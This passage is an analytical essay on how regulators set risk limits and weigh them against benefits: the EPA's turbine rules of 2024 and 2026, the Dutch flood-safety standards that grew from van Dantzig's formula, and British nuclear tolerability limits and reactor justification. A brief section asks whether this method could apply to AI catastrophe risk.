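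Many of the turbines covered by the proposal would have needed selective catalytic reduction, a device that uses ammonia to break down nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. Because its staff had no time to model air quality, EPA multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average health benefit per ton. For particles alone, the 2032 benefit was 2,659 tons × $16,800 × 1.1756, or about $53 million. The last number converts 2019 dollars to 2023 dollars. Using a second epidemiological study gave about $110 million. Less ozone added $15 million or $120 million, again depending on the study. Averaged over 2025 to 2032 and discounted at 2%, the benefits of cutting nitrogen oxides were between $27 million and $92 million a year.

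These figures do not include two harms from the devices. Some ammonia escapes and forms particles, and the devices make turbines slightly less efficient, which raises carbon dioxide emissions. Subtracting both harms leaves a total of between $107 million and $505 million over the period, the range that Environmental Defense Fund (2026) cited in a petition against the final rule.

Utility Dive reported that the proposal was expected to cost $166 million, so the EPA's own range ran from a net loss of about $59 million to a net gain of about $339 million. In its fact sheet, *Proposal to Strengthen the New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2024), the agency advertised the top of that range, net benefits of up to $340 million. Readers of the full analysis could see that the low estimate was a net loss, and that most of the gap between the low and high estimates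 came from the choice of ozone study.

### What the final rule left out

The Trump administration's final rule, issued in January 2026, required catalytic reduction only for large, heavily used turbines. It also loosened the limit that had applied since 2006 to one group of large, efficient turbines that run less often. EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives the new estimates, and the table compares them with those for the proposal.

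| | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides in 2032 | 2,659 tons less | 15 to 296 tons less |
| Ammonia in 2032 | 232 tons more | 54 tons more |
| Effect on industry, 2025–2032 | $166 million cost | $6 million to $87 million saving |
| Benefit of cutting nitrogen oxides | $27 million or $92 million a year | No dollar figure |

The final rule may even raise emissions slightly in its early years, by 41 to 88 tons in 2027. It saves industry $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate and $6 million to $27.5 million at 7%. Utility Dive reported only the $87 million, citing the EPA's fact sheet. So each administration publicized the most favorable end of its range.

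Most of the saving is fuel. The EPA counted the fuel that efficient turbines would save over a 30-year life but listed their extra pollution only through 2032. Putting a dollar value on the pollution would have made that mismatch easier to spot, because both effects would have been in one sum.

The EPA said it dropped the health figures because its past practice had given the public "a false sense of precision". It objected to single estimates, and to the benefit-per-ton shortcut because it applies one national average to places with different weather and populations. It also questioned whether cleaner air brings any benefit in areas that already meet the national standard. The agency wrote that it would keep counting tons of pollution until it was confident enough in the modeling to assign them a dollar value. The policy extended beyond turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering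 Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) described an internal email ordering that similar language, including the phrase "false precision", be added to the analyses for all new clean-air rules, including the planned repeal of greenhouse gas limits on power plants.

Part of this complaint is fair. The EPA had no benefit-per-ton figure for turbines and borrowed the one for industrial boilers, and its two ozone estimates differed about eightfold. But readers know about both problems because the EPA disclosed them in its 2024 analysis. It also recalculated the results using figures for power plants and for oil and gas pipelines, which changed the totals by 8% to 23%. The agency could have expressed its doubts with a range, as Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*.

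Hubbell and Krupnick make the same point at length. Hubbell has a stake in it because he led the team that built the EPA's benefits software, which produces both a central figure and a probability distribution for each estimate. The two also note that the EPA did not hold costs to the standard it set for benefits. In its 2026 analysis, the agency discusses uncertainty in the cost estimates in only a few lines, concludes that the estimates may be too high, and still reports them to three significant figures.

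The two sides disagree about what the national standard means. Suppose the invented city's air already meets the standard of 9 micrograms and improves from 8 to 7. If pollution below the standard does no harm, the benefit falls from $768 million to zero. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the standard is a policy choice about an adequate margin of safety, and that expert panels have repeatedly found no threshold below which particles are harmless. The EPA itself wrote in 2024 that studies supported a straight-line relationship between particle levels and harm, though it was less sure of the shape below about 8 micrograms. That uncertainty might justify publishing a wider range, but it is a weak reason to publish no estimate, especially for places with dirtier air, where the doubt doesn't arise.

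### A price that went implicit

Agency spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch defended the change in a statement to the Los Angeles Times (*EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*, 2026): "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." The final analysis does describe in words the diseases that ozone causes. Richard Revesz, an environmental law scholar at New York University, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar value are easier to ignore when the costs still have one.

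The way the EPA chose its limits supports Revesz's argument. It rejected catalytic reduction for most turbines largely because each ton of nitrogen oxides removed would cost too much. According to the petition, the agency justified this by citing two older decisions, one that accepted a cost of $7,400 a ton and one that rejected $12,000, both in 2024 dollars. The second decision was about haze in North Dakota and aimed to improve visibility, not health.

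A regulator who won't spend $12,000 to remove a ton of pollution acts as if that ton does less than $12,000 of harm, unless some other consideration decides the matter. Dividing the 2032 benefits in the 2024 figures by the tons avoided gives about $25,000 a ton on the low estimate and $86,000 on the high one. Subtracting the harm from ammonia and carbon dioxide leaves roughly $14,000 to $65,000. Even the lowest figure is slightly above $12,000, but some of the controls the EPA rejected would have cost far more than $14,000 a ton. Because the document omits the health value, the EPA didn't have to explain why it stopped at $12,000, and an outsider needs the previous administration's analysis to see that a price exists.

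The defense has some legal support. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to take cost into account when it sets standards for new turbines, and the petitioners concede that the agency doesn't have to run a formal cost-benefit test. Hirsch could be right that officials considered health in some other way. But nobody outside the agency can confirm this, because the rule contains no comparison of the health harm with the savings.

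### The lawsuits, and what the law requires

On March 16, 2026, the Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups asked the EPA to reconsider the rule. Six organizations, including the Sierra Club and the American Lung Association, sued the same day in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*. The oil and gas industry also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026).

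The petition argues that an agency reversing a long-standing policy must give reasons that address the facts behind the old one, and that the EPA did not mention its own economic guidelines or the scientific panels that had approved its methods. It also argues that the public had no chance to comment on the change, because the proposal included the health figures and did not indicate that the EPA would drop them. Both arguments concern explanation and procedure, so even if a court accepted them, the EPA might be able to drop the figures again with a longer justification and a comment period.

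Dollar estimates of health benefits can matter little in court. The EPA had said that its 2024 standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and yield up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. In November 2025 the agency, under new leadership, told the court that the standard was unlawful. The court left it in place anyway, rejecting a challenge from states and industry (Lawrence, 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*). The EPA cannot legally consider cost when it sets such standards, so the 77-to-1 ratio informed the public debate but could not be the legal reason for the limit.

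Jeff Holmstead, who led the EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that agencies must consider both benefits and costs, but that the courts have not ruled on how and no enforceable rule makes the EPA use one method (remarks posted by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026). The executive order on regulatory analysis asks for numbers only as far as an agency can "usefully" estimate them, and the EPA can decide that a number is no longer useful. Because the duty to disclose came without a fixed method, the EPA could stop putting a dollar value on benefits while still publishing costs in dollars. The senior discount was easier to fight than the turbine rule because its opponents could object to a specific number and demand a larger one, while opponents of the turbine rule have to ask a court to make the EPA provide a number at all.

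Congress has set a stricter requirement for the EPA's periodic reports on the Clean Air Act as a whole. When the EPA assigns numerical values to benefits in those reports, it may not assume by default that a benefit is worth zero unless specific data support that. The petitioners acknowledge that this provision does not apply directly to individual rules like the one for turbines.

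## Dutch flood limits calculated from costs and losses

Dutch officials began setting flood limits with a formula that compared, in money, the losses from a flood with the cost of preventing one. On 1 February 1953 a storm surge broke the dikes in the southwestern Netherlands, killed more than 1,800 people and did damage worth about a tenth of the country's annual output. Within three weeks the government appointed the Delta Committee, made up largely of hydraulic engineers, to prevent another such flood. The committee asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam for advice, and David van Dantzig took on the question of how high a dike should be.

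### The model

Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder counted how often high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, had passed each level since 1888. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the counts fell on a nearly straight line, with no sign of a maximum. Every dike therefore has some chance of being too low. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, wrote the chance that the sea passes height h in a given year as

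p(h) = c × e^(−ah)

The rate *a* measures how quickly extreme water levels become rarer as height increases. At van Dantzig's value of 2.6 per meter, each extra meter of dike divides the chance of a flood by about 13.

He then took a single polder, an area below sea level with dikes around it. If the water stays below the level at which the dike breaks, nothing happens. If it rises higher, the polder loses everything in it, worth V. Raising the dike by X meters costs a fixed sum I₀ plus k for each meter. If p₀ is the present chance of a flood, the expected loss after the work is p₀e^(−aX) × V a year. Dividing that by the interest rate d gives the sum the country would have to set aside today to cover all future floods on average. The total cost is then

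I₀ + kX + (p₀V ÷ d) × e^(−aX)

A higher dike raises the second term and shrinks the third. The total is lowest where one more centimeter costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where

k = (aV ÷ d) × p₀e^(−aX)

Since p₀e^(−aX) is the chance of a flood after the work, the best probability is

p* = dk ÷ (aV)

So the limit should be stricter where there is more to lose, and looser where dikes are expensive or the interest rate is high. If the wealth behind the dike grows over time, d becomes the interest rate minus the growth rate.

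Van Dantzig put V at 10 billion guilders, k at 42 million guilders a meter and d at 2%. That gives

p* = (0.02 × 42 million) ÷ (2.6 × 10 billion) ≈ 1 in 31,000 a year

In his calculation, the existing dike would fail at a sea level of 4.25 meters, which had a probability of about 1 in 260 a year. Reducing that probability to 1 in 31,000 would mean raising the dike by about 1.8 meters.

These were the worst values he thought realistic for each constant. He also allowed for land sinking a meter per century and for rebuilding every 75 years, and he doubled V to cover things without a market price. This raised the answer to 6.73 meters. He thought it too pessimistic to assume the worst of everything at once, and judged that about 6 meters was safe enough.

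Van Dantzig doubled V to account for human lives, and he was uncomfortable doing so. He looked at what the state spent to save lives at railway crossings and in factories and found that the amounts varied too much to give a norm. Any sum he considered acceptable per life would have raised the dike by a barely noticeable amount, and he thought it made no sense to add a centimeter to account for deaths. Doubling V adds 27 centimeters. Applied to the 1953 flood, it values each life lost at roughly a million guilders. (The article prints 100,000, which does not fit its figures for damage and deaths.) He concluded that the responsible authorities had to choose this factor, since no science could supply it. He also warned that even the choice of best estimates was somewhat arbitrary, so that "part of this ultimate decision already hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

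### Working backward from a limit

Anyone who knows the limit and the costs can rearrange the formula to find V:

V = dk ÷ (a × p*)

An outsider can learn more from this than from the implied minimum benefit, because a yes-or-no decision shows only that the benefit was large enough. A dike can be any height, so an authority that stops at a certain height has judged the last centimeter worth its cost and the next one not. If it was really weighing costs against losses, its limit gives an estimate of V, not only a lower bound.

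Van Dantzig and his colleague J. Kriens tried a version of this in Mathematisch Centrum's *Rapport Delta Commissie 3* (1960). Parliament had already accepted the Delta Plan, a scheme to close off several sea inlets in the southwest, so there was nothing left to optimize. They instead inferred from that decision that the state must value what lay behind the new dams at 6.5 billion guilders or more. They could infer only a minimum because parliament had voted on a whole plan. They thought the area's material wealth alone might justify the plan, but their estimates were too rough to rule out that it also rested on "imponderable values".

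For Central Holland, the densely populated area that includes Rotterdam and The Hague, the same report calculated a best height of about 6 meters and a flood probability of 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000. The government adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000. With that limit and van Dantzig's 1956 values for the other constants, the formula gives a V of about 3.2 billion guilders, a third of what he thought the goods alone were worth. Using 3% for d raises V to only 4.8 billion. Whatever the constants are, moving from 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 10,000 divides the implied V by 12.5.

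The Dutch are unlikely to have thought so little of Holland. A better explanation is that the committee reached its number by another route.

### Where 1 in 10,000 came from

In its final report, the Delta Committee (1962) chose a starting flood level by considering how much worse the 1953 flood could have been. The water reached 3.85 meters at Hook of Holland, of which 0.81 meters was the ordinary tide and 3.04 meters the effect of the storm. A few hours earlier, the storm had pushed the water 3.30 meters above the tide, and a tide two weeks before had been 0.44 meters higher. If those had coincided, the water would have stood about 0.7 meters higher, and a worse storm track could have added more. The committee therefore chose 5 meters, while stressing that no level offers absolute safety. That figure is close to the level of about 5.1 meters that, according to Mathematisch Centrum, the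 sea passes once in 10,000 years.

The two figures also measure different things. According to *Optimization Example*, from a TU Delft textbook, 1 in 10,000 was chosen in later political discussions and applied to design water levels, which a dike has to withstand. Van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000 refers to the level at which the dike breaks, which in a well-built dike should be higher and therefore rarer. This safety margin may explain part of the gap between the figures.

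That assumption was generous. Engineers later calculated the actual flood probabilities, and *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind 2014) reports that they were on average two to five times higher than the legal limits suggested. One important reason was piping, in which water seeps under a dike and carries the soil away before the sea reaches the top. Although the limits had been public for half a century, most of the public and every recent advisory committee had misread them as the maximum chance of a flood.

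Kind writes that the 1960 analysis "resulted in" a standard of 1 in 10,000, but the analysis itself gives 8 in a million. Mathematisch Centrum also calculated that a dike 46 centimeters too low wastes as much money as 53 centimeters of dike would cost, while one 46 centimeters too high wastes only the cost of 21 centimeters. On economic grounds, a committee unsure of its numbers should therefore have erred toward a higher dike.

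The other limits involved less calculation. Kind explains that the committee scaled the coastal limits by comparing each area's possible damage with Central Holland's, and ignored the cost of the dikes. A different committee set the limit of 1 in 1,250 for the big rivers in 1993. That committee did not consider a stricter limit because dike works had spoiled much of the river landscape.

### Doing the calculation again

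Van Dantzig's formula mistakenly set the same flood probability after every dike rebuilding. If the wealth behind a dike keeps growing, each flood would destroy more than the last, so the probability should fall over time. Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, found the error in the early 2000s while studying river works. The old formula was "still in use" when he published *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006). The correction was possible because the formula had been published, but it came nearly fifty years later.

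In the corrected model, the flood probability rises slowly as the sea rises and the soil sinks, then drops when the government rebuilds the dike. Each rise starts and ends lower than the one before. Kind used a version of the model to calculate the best limit for 2050 in every part of the country. He counted €7 million for each death, about €100,000 for each serious injury and €2,500 for the distress of each person evacuated. Counting lives now had a larger effect than in the earlier calculation, where it added only a centimeter. In the area along the waterway east of Hook of Holland, a flood would kill an estimated 3,131 people, and their deaths make up about €22 billion of the €36 billion in damage.

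Kind also found a rule of thumb that makes the results easy to check:

1 ÷ p* ≈ 38 × (damage from a flood ÷ cost of making floods ten times rarer)

Van Dantzig's formula has the same form. At the government's discount rate of 5.5%, it gives about 42 in place of 38.

An outsider can also use that rule to work backward from the legal limits that applied before 2017, reading them as flood probabilities, as most people did. The fourth column of the table gives the results. The other figures are Kind's.

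| Area | Legal limit before 2017 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Damage implied by the limit | Estimated damage in 2050 | Calculated best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Holland coast | 1 in 10,000 | €313 million | €82 billion | €68 billion | 1 in 9,300 |
| Betuwe, between the rivers | 1 in 1,250 | €850 million | €28 billion | €71 billion | 1 in 2,700 |
| Gelderse Vallei, Rhine side | 1 in 1,250 | €14 million | €0.5 billion | €58 billion | 1 in 159,600 |
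| Western Zeelandic Flanders | 1 in 4,000 | €280 million | €29 billion | €1.9 billion | 1 in 200 |

The old limit was close to right for the South Holland coast. Taken literally, though, the old limits implied a value for the Gelderse Vallei of less than 1% of what a flood there would destroy, and a value for western Zeelandic Flanders of about fifteen times the loss a flood would cause there. Nobody held either view. Working backward from the limits can't reveal a valuation that nobody made, but it quickly shows that they were never set by comparing costs with losses.

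The new figures are very uncertain. Kind drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs, and the top of the 80% range for each limit was on average five times the bottom. An optimum of 1 in 2,000, for example, could have a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of the areas changed much less than the individual numbers.

The calculation was enough to change a decision. In 2008 a second Delta Committee had advised making every limit at least ten times stricter, at an estimated cost of €11.5 billion, without a cost-benefit analysis. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014) reports that the calculation supported stricter limits in only three regions, for €3.7 billion. In those regions, the damage avoided in the first year would be worth at least 5.5% of the investment, compared with about 1% elsewhere. In a letter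 of May 2012 the state secretary for infrastructure and the environment wrote that a general tenfold increase was unnecessary, and the second committee's chairman agreed later that year. This is the modelers' own account, and they had spent years presenting the work to ministries and water boards. But the outcome is on the public record, and the published comparison is the most obvious reason for it.

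### The limits since 2017

Since 2017 Dutch law has limited the chance of flooding itself, separately for each stretch of dike. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a draft course text, describes three calculations behind the new limits. The first finds the cost-benefit optimum. The second finds how rare a flood must be to keep a person's yearly risk of drowning below 1 in 100,000. The third covers group risk, the chance that a single flood kills a great many people.

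The individual minimum exists because the cheapest option is to allow more frequent flooding where few people live behind a long and expensive dike. Eijgenraam and colleagues call the choice of limits a "massive trade-off between efficiency and equity". The state secretary who accepted their results also asked for a minimum level of protection everywhere.

Kind's figures for western Zuid-Beveland, in the southwest, give a rough idea of when the minimum requires more protection than the cost-benefit optimum, though they don't show the legal limit there. A flood would affect 14,103 people and kill 179, or about 1.3% of them. The calculated optimum is a flood probability of 1 in 700 a year, which leaves the average resident with a yearly risk of dying in a flood of about 1.8 in 100,000. Reducing that risk to 1 in 100,000 would require a flood probability of no more than 1 in 1,270 a year. If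 cost rises in proportion to dike height, the extra protection costs about €84 million and avoids about €3.8 million of damage a year. That 4.5% return is below the 5.5% the government requires, so the extra protection would fail a pure cost-benefit test. In this example, the guarantee has a net cost of roughly €0.8 million a year, which is visible because both calculations are public.

Group risk accounts for how many people a single flood would kill. At the optimum limits for western Zuid-Beveland and the area east of Hook of Holland, floods would kill about one person every four years on average in each area. But a flood would kill 179 people in western Zuid-Beveland and more than 3,000 east of Hook of Holland. The cost-benefit calculation treats the two areas' risks alike, while the group-risk test, like the Dutch nuclear limit described earlier, is stricter for the larger disaster.

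### What the method needs, and whether AI has it

The Dutch could extrapolate from measured water levels, but in the hundred years to 1958 the sea at Hook of Holland had passed 3 meters only twice. Estimating the height of a 1-in-10,000-year flood meant extrapolating to a period a hundred times longer than that record, and van Dantzig noticed that the highest floods tended to exceed what his fitted line predicted. He could still use the line's slope to estimate how much an extra meter of dike would reduce the chance of flooding. AI developers have few serious incidents to count, as researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI pointed out, and no measurements of how much additional safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe. The method might still suit harms such as AI-assisted fraud, where losses occur often enough to count.

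The formula also requires the loss to have an upper bound. In Van Dantzig's case, the loss was limited to what the polder contained, and he assumed that the dikes would be repaired within a year. He did consider a flood so large that the country could not recover, but wrote only that the loss would then jump and that he could say nothing more about it. As V grows, p* shrinks toward zero, so for an AI catastrophe that threatened everyone, the formula would justify almost any spending on safety.

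Construction costs were the easiest part of the calculation. For the new limits, engineers divided the dikes into 652 sections and priced twenty different heights for each. The equivalent for AI includes the expense of testing and security, which a developer can estimate, and the forgone benefits, which nobody has measured well. The Dutch didn't need to measure the benefits of living behind the dikes, because they assumed people would stay and asked only how much to spend on protecting them.

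Finally, a single authority has to bear both the cost of protection and the losses from a disaster. The Dutch state pays most of the cost of strengthening dikes, and Kind assumed that it would also compensate households for 75% of their flood losses, though no law requires this. If it compensated them for only 50%, the premium he added for households' fear of ruin would rise from 8% of material damage to 41%. An AI developer is much further from meeting this condition, since it receives the revenue while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Under van Dantzig's formula, a company that counted only a hundredth of the total loss would choose a probability of disaster a hundred times higher than is optimal for the public.

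## British nuclear risk limits and the separate test of benefits

Van Dantzig's formula combines costs and losses in a single sum. In Britain, by contrast, a safety regulator publishes limits on the risk from a nuclear power station, and a minister decides separately whether the benefits justify it.

Britain's nuclear risk limits grew out of the 1980s planning inquiry into Sizewell B, a new type of reactor that the state-owned electricity utility wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, reported in 1986 that people had too little information to understand how the country regulated nuclear safety. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator at the time, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*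 (1992), many experts had until then believed such figures were too difficult for most people to grasp.

HSE published the first version on 4 February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. By late July, 24 organizations and individuals had sent comments. A second inquiry, led by the barrister Michael Barnes, examined the document while considering a new station at Hinkley Point in Somerset. HSE revised the document in 1992. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach beyond nuclear power.

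### How HSE chose the numbers

HSE sorts risks into three bands. Above an upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost, even if doing so puts it out of business. Below a lower limit, the regulator need not ask for further improvement. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a duty known as ALARP.

The table gives the 1992 figures. Its last column shows each risk multiplied by £660,000, the value of a statistical life that the Department of Transport used for road schemes at the time.

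| Yearly risk of death | Use | Main comparison | Value per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | The riskiest jobs that large groups accept | £660 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for a member of the public | A tenth of the workers' limit | £66 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | Barnes's proposal for Hinkley Point | £6.60 |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home | 66p |

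HSE started with workers and found that about 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any substantial group ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots ran more. Members of the public have less choice about living with a nuclear plant, so HSE thought their limit should be at least ten times stricter. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten, but remarked that the resulting limit happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

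The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) described tolerating a risk as "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits". But these comparisons use risks that other people accept for benefits of their own. A miner, for example, accepts danger in return for wages, which a family living beside a reactor doesn't receive. HSE noted that the French utility EdF gave people living near its plants cheaper electricity and subsidized local amenities.

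The limits also imply very little about what nuclear power is worth. If 1,000 people each faced the maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and each death were valued at £660,000, the implied minimum benefit would be £66,000 a year. Even if £660,000 is far too low, as HSE suggested it might be for dreaded or involuntary risks, almost any working power station would provide more than that minimum.

Layfield had recommended something closer to the Dutch method, with the regulator basing its safety levels on cost-benefit analysis as far as practicable. HSE replied that it could not estimate the probabilities and consequences of rare accidents accurately enough. It added that a single total can give a false impression of precision and leave the public facing an "impenetrable 'black box'". Both objections are fair, but a limit derived from the dangers of mining is not much more transparent.

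Publishing the limits gave critics specific figures to dispute. Barnes proposed that nobody near the new Hinkley Point station should face a risk above 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general, but adopted his figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. The change may have required little of the industry, since HSE chose the benchmark partly because a new station could broadly achieve it.

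HSE found it harder to set a limit for large accidents. It looked at the Thames Barrier, whose designers had aimed for a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 a year that a tide would overtop it, and at the chemical and oil plants on Canvey Island, where the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000. From comparisons like these, HSE concluded in the 1988 version that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole program of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. In 1992 HSE no longer thought it could set a maximum for a program from risk estimates alone, because the maximum would also depend on "whatever benefit society chooses to assign to nuclear power", so it relied on a limit for each plant instead.

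HSE was more open about a hidden benefit when it advised councils on building near hazardous chemical sites. It assumed that each development brought an "average" degree of planning benefit. If a council strongly favored a project, HSE was willing to discuss what that meant for the case. So at least some of its risk criteria contained a benefit estimate that most readers would not have known about.

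### Gross disproportion

Between the two limits, the law lets an operator refuse a safeguard only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the operator refuse as soon as the cost exceeded the benefit.

Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying because of it, which averages one death every ten years. A filter that halves the risk would prevent two deaths over a 40-year life, worth £1.32 million at £660,000 each, ignoring discounting and any damage other than deaths. If the filter costs £3 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If gross disproportion means a cost at least three times the benefit, the threshold rises to £3.96 million and the operator has to install the filter. If it means ten times, the operator has to install even a £13 million filter.

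HSE wrote that the multiplier should rise with the level of risk, but the courts had never defined it. Neither the regulator nor the companies wanted them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. HSE also wrote that in most cases each extra safeguard soon adds much less safety than the last, so it is usually easy to see where to stop. In the other cases, an outsider who knows the cost of the filter and the number of deaths it would prevent still can't tell whether the operator must buy it.

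This calculation does not include the plant's usefulness. The station could power a million homes or produce nothing anybody needs without changing whether the operator must fit the £3 million filter. HSE wrote explicitly that a safety regulator is concerned with whether the additional benefits of a safer plant justify the additional cost, and not with the overall benefits of a nuclear station, which it left to Parliament and the public.

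### The minister's test

Before anyone uses a new type of reactor, a minister must now decide whether its economic, social or other benefits justify the harm it may do to health. This requirement is in the Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004. The principle comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, which recommends that nobody start a new practice involving radiation unless it does enough good to offset the harm. European law adopted the principle, and the 2004 regulations put it into British law.

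In June 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied on behalf of four reactor designs. Two rounds of consultation drew 196 and 180 written responses. In October 2010 Chris Huhne, the Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change, ruled on two of the designs, the EPR from the French company Areva and the AP1000 from the American company Westinghouse. Layfield and Barnes had tested the safety case in public inquiries, but Huhne decided that an inquiry into his decisions would not be "expedient", as he explained in the UK government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*.

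The reasons for the first decision appear in the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2010). The table sets out Huhne's summary of the case for the EPR. Radiation doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and the average person in Britain receives 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures.

| | In numbers | In words |
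|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon electricity | 1,600 to 1,660 megawatts for most of the reactor's life | A significant benefit |
| Energy security and the economy | None | Higher costs without nuclear power; new jobs and skills |
| Radiation from normal operation | Legal limit of 1 mSv a year from all regulated sources; no more than 0.3 mSv from one new source | Very low harm |
| Radioactive waste | None | Very small harm |
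| Accidents and attacks | None | A very small likelihood |

Huhne acknowledged that he was balancing things "not obviously comparable in their substance and effect", but said this had been no obstacle and concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the harm. He gave Parliament the same reasons for both reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *UK government clears path for nuclear new build*, he said the designs were clearly needed because of energy security and carbon emissions, while the harm from radiation would be low and well controlled.

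Radiation from normal operation was the only part of the harm with a usable number. The department reported that 1 mSv a year adds a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 20,000 a year. At that rate, the full 0.3 mSv from a new station would add a risk of about 1 in 67,000, which is within HSE's limit for the public but above its benchmark for new stations. Actual doses should be far lower. In EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for the British EPR, the designers' targets for workers and the public match HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million a year, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.02 mSv.

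The benefits had no such common measure. Huhne judged that moving to low-carbon power without nuclear stations would cost Britain significantly more, but he did not quantify the difference in his summary of reasons. The department also described the procedure as high-level and said it did not compare methods of producing electricity or reactor designs. As Fischhoff's example of the driver illustrated, the benefit that matters in such a choice is the advantage over the best alternative, which this procedure was not designed to measure.

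The missing figures matter in law too. The UK government's *Justification Decision (Generation of Electricity by the EPR Nuclear Reactor) Regulations 2010* also approve later versions of the EPR, provided that their balance of benefits and detriments "does not materially differ" from the original's. Without a measured balance, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a later version differed materially, except in an extreme case.

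In December 2014 Huhne's successor, Ed Davey, approved a third design, Hitachi-GE's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, under the same regulations (World Nuclear News, *Regulatory justification for UK ABWR*, 2014).

### Joining the two halves

A rough comparison in money would not have been difficult. If a severe accident at an EPR would cost £100 billion, a figure invented for illustration, and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be £1 million a year. HSE had written in 1992 that the chance of a large release from a modern station was significantly lower than 1 in 100,000 a year. A 1,600-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 12.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of a penny per kilowatt-hour. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, it would be about 0.8 pence.

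On these figures, Huhne's conclusion looks sound as far as accidents are concerned. The calculation shows that a critic would have to argue that the probability is badly wrong, that the loss is far greater than £100 billion, or that something cheaper could supply the same low-carbon power. A reader cannot tell from Huhne's words "very small" and "significant" how wrong any of the estimates would have to be to change the conclusion.

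Separating the safety decision from the test of benefits made the risks easier to see. HSE could decide on a license on safety alone, so it had no reason to adjust a risk estimate to suit a popular project. In 1988, for example, HSE estimated that 20 modern reactors were about a tenth as likely to cause a major accident as the Canvey Island plants. Its 1992 revision took more account of human error and put the risk from between 20 and 50 reactors at about the same level as Canvey's. Anyone who compared the two versions could work out that the estimated risk per reactor had risen four to ten times.

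The tradeoff between risk and benefit became harder to find because each side relied on the other. HSE left the benefits to Parliament and the public. An assessor who later reviewed the EPR's radiation protection for HSE noted that HSE did not regulate justification and that its safety principles did not cover it. Huhne relied on the regulators to keep the harm "within acceptable limits". He decided before they had finished their work, as they expected to publish their detailed findings on the design in summer 2011. He could reopen the decision if important new evidence appeared, and the regulators could still have refused the reactor, but neither step would have required anyone to compare the final risk estimate with the benefits.

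### The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce

By 2025 the government was more worried that regulation was stopping new stations, and it appointed the economist John Fingleton to lead a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. Its interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) described complaints that uncertainty about the meaning of "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and discouraged people from challenging costly decisions. In November, Fingleton (2025) wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that Britain was the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and that regulators often made decisions out of proportion to the actual risk. He partly blamed a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success".

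That complaint follows from the split. A regulator that counts only the cost of a safeguard and the risk it removes leaves out the benefits lost when a station is delayed. In American regulatory analysis, that loss would count as a forgone benefit. But the taskforce didn't reconsider whether nuclear power is worth its risks. It took the government's commitment to new stations as given and discussed their benefits mainly to judge whether regulation was proportionate.

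One of its 47 recommendations is that the government, not individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. The lawyer Nail (2025) pointed out in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* that this could affect other industries, because the gross disproportion test applies throughout British health and safety law. There is a democratic case for the change, since HSE itself wrote that the final judgment on a risk did not belong to experts alone. But ministers who want more reactors would then choose the limit, and unless they published their reasoning, nobody could tell how much of any loosening reflected the benefits they expected.

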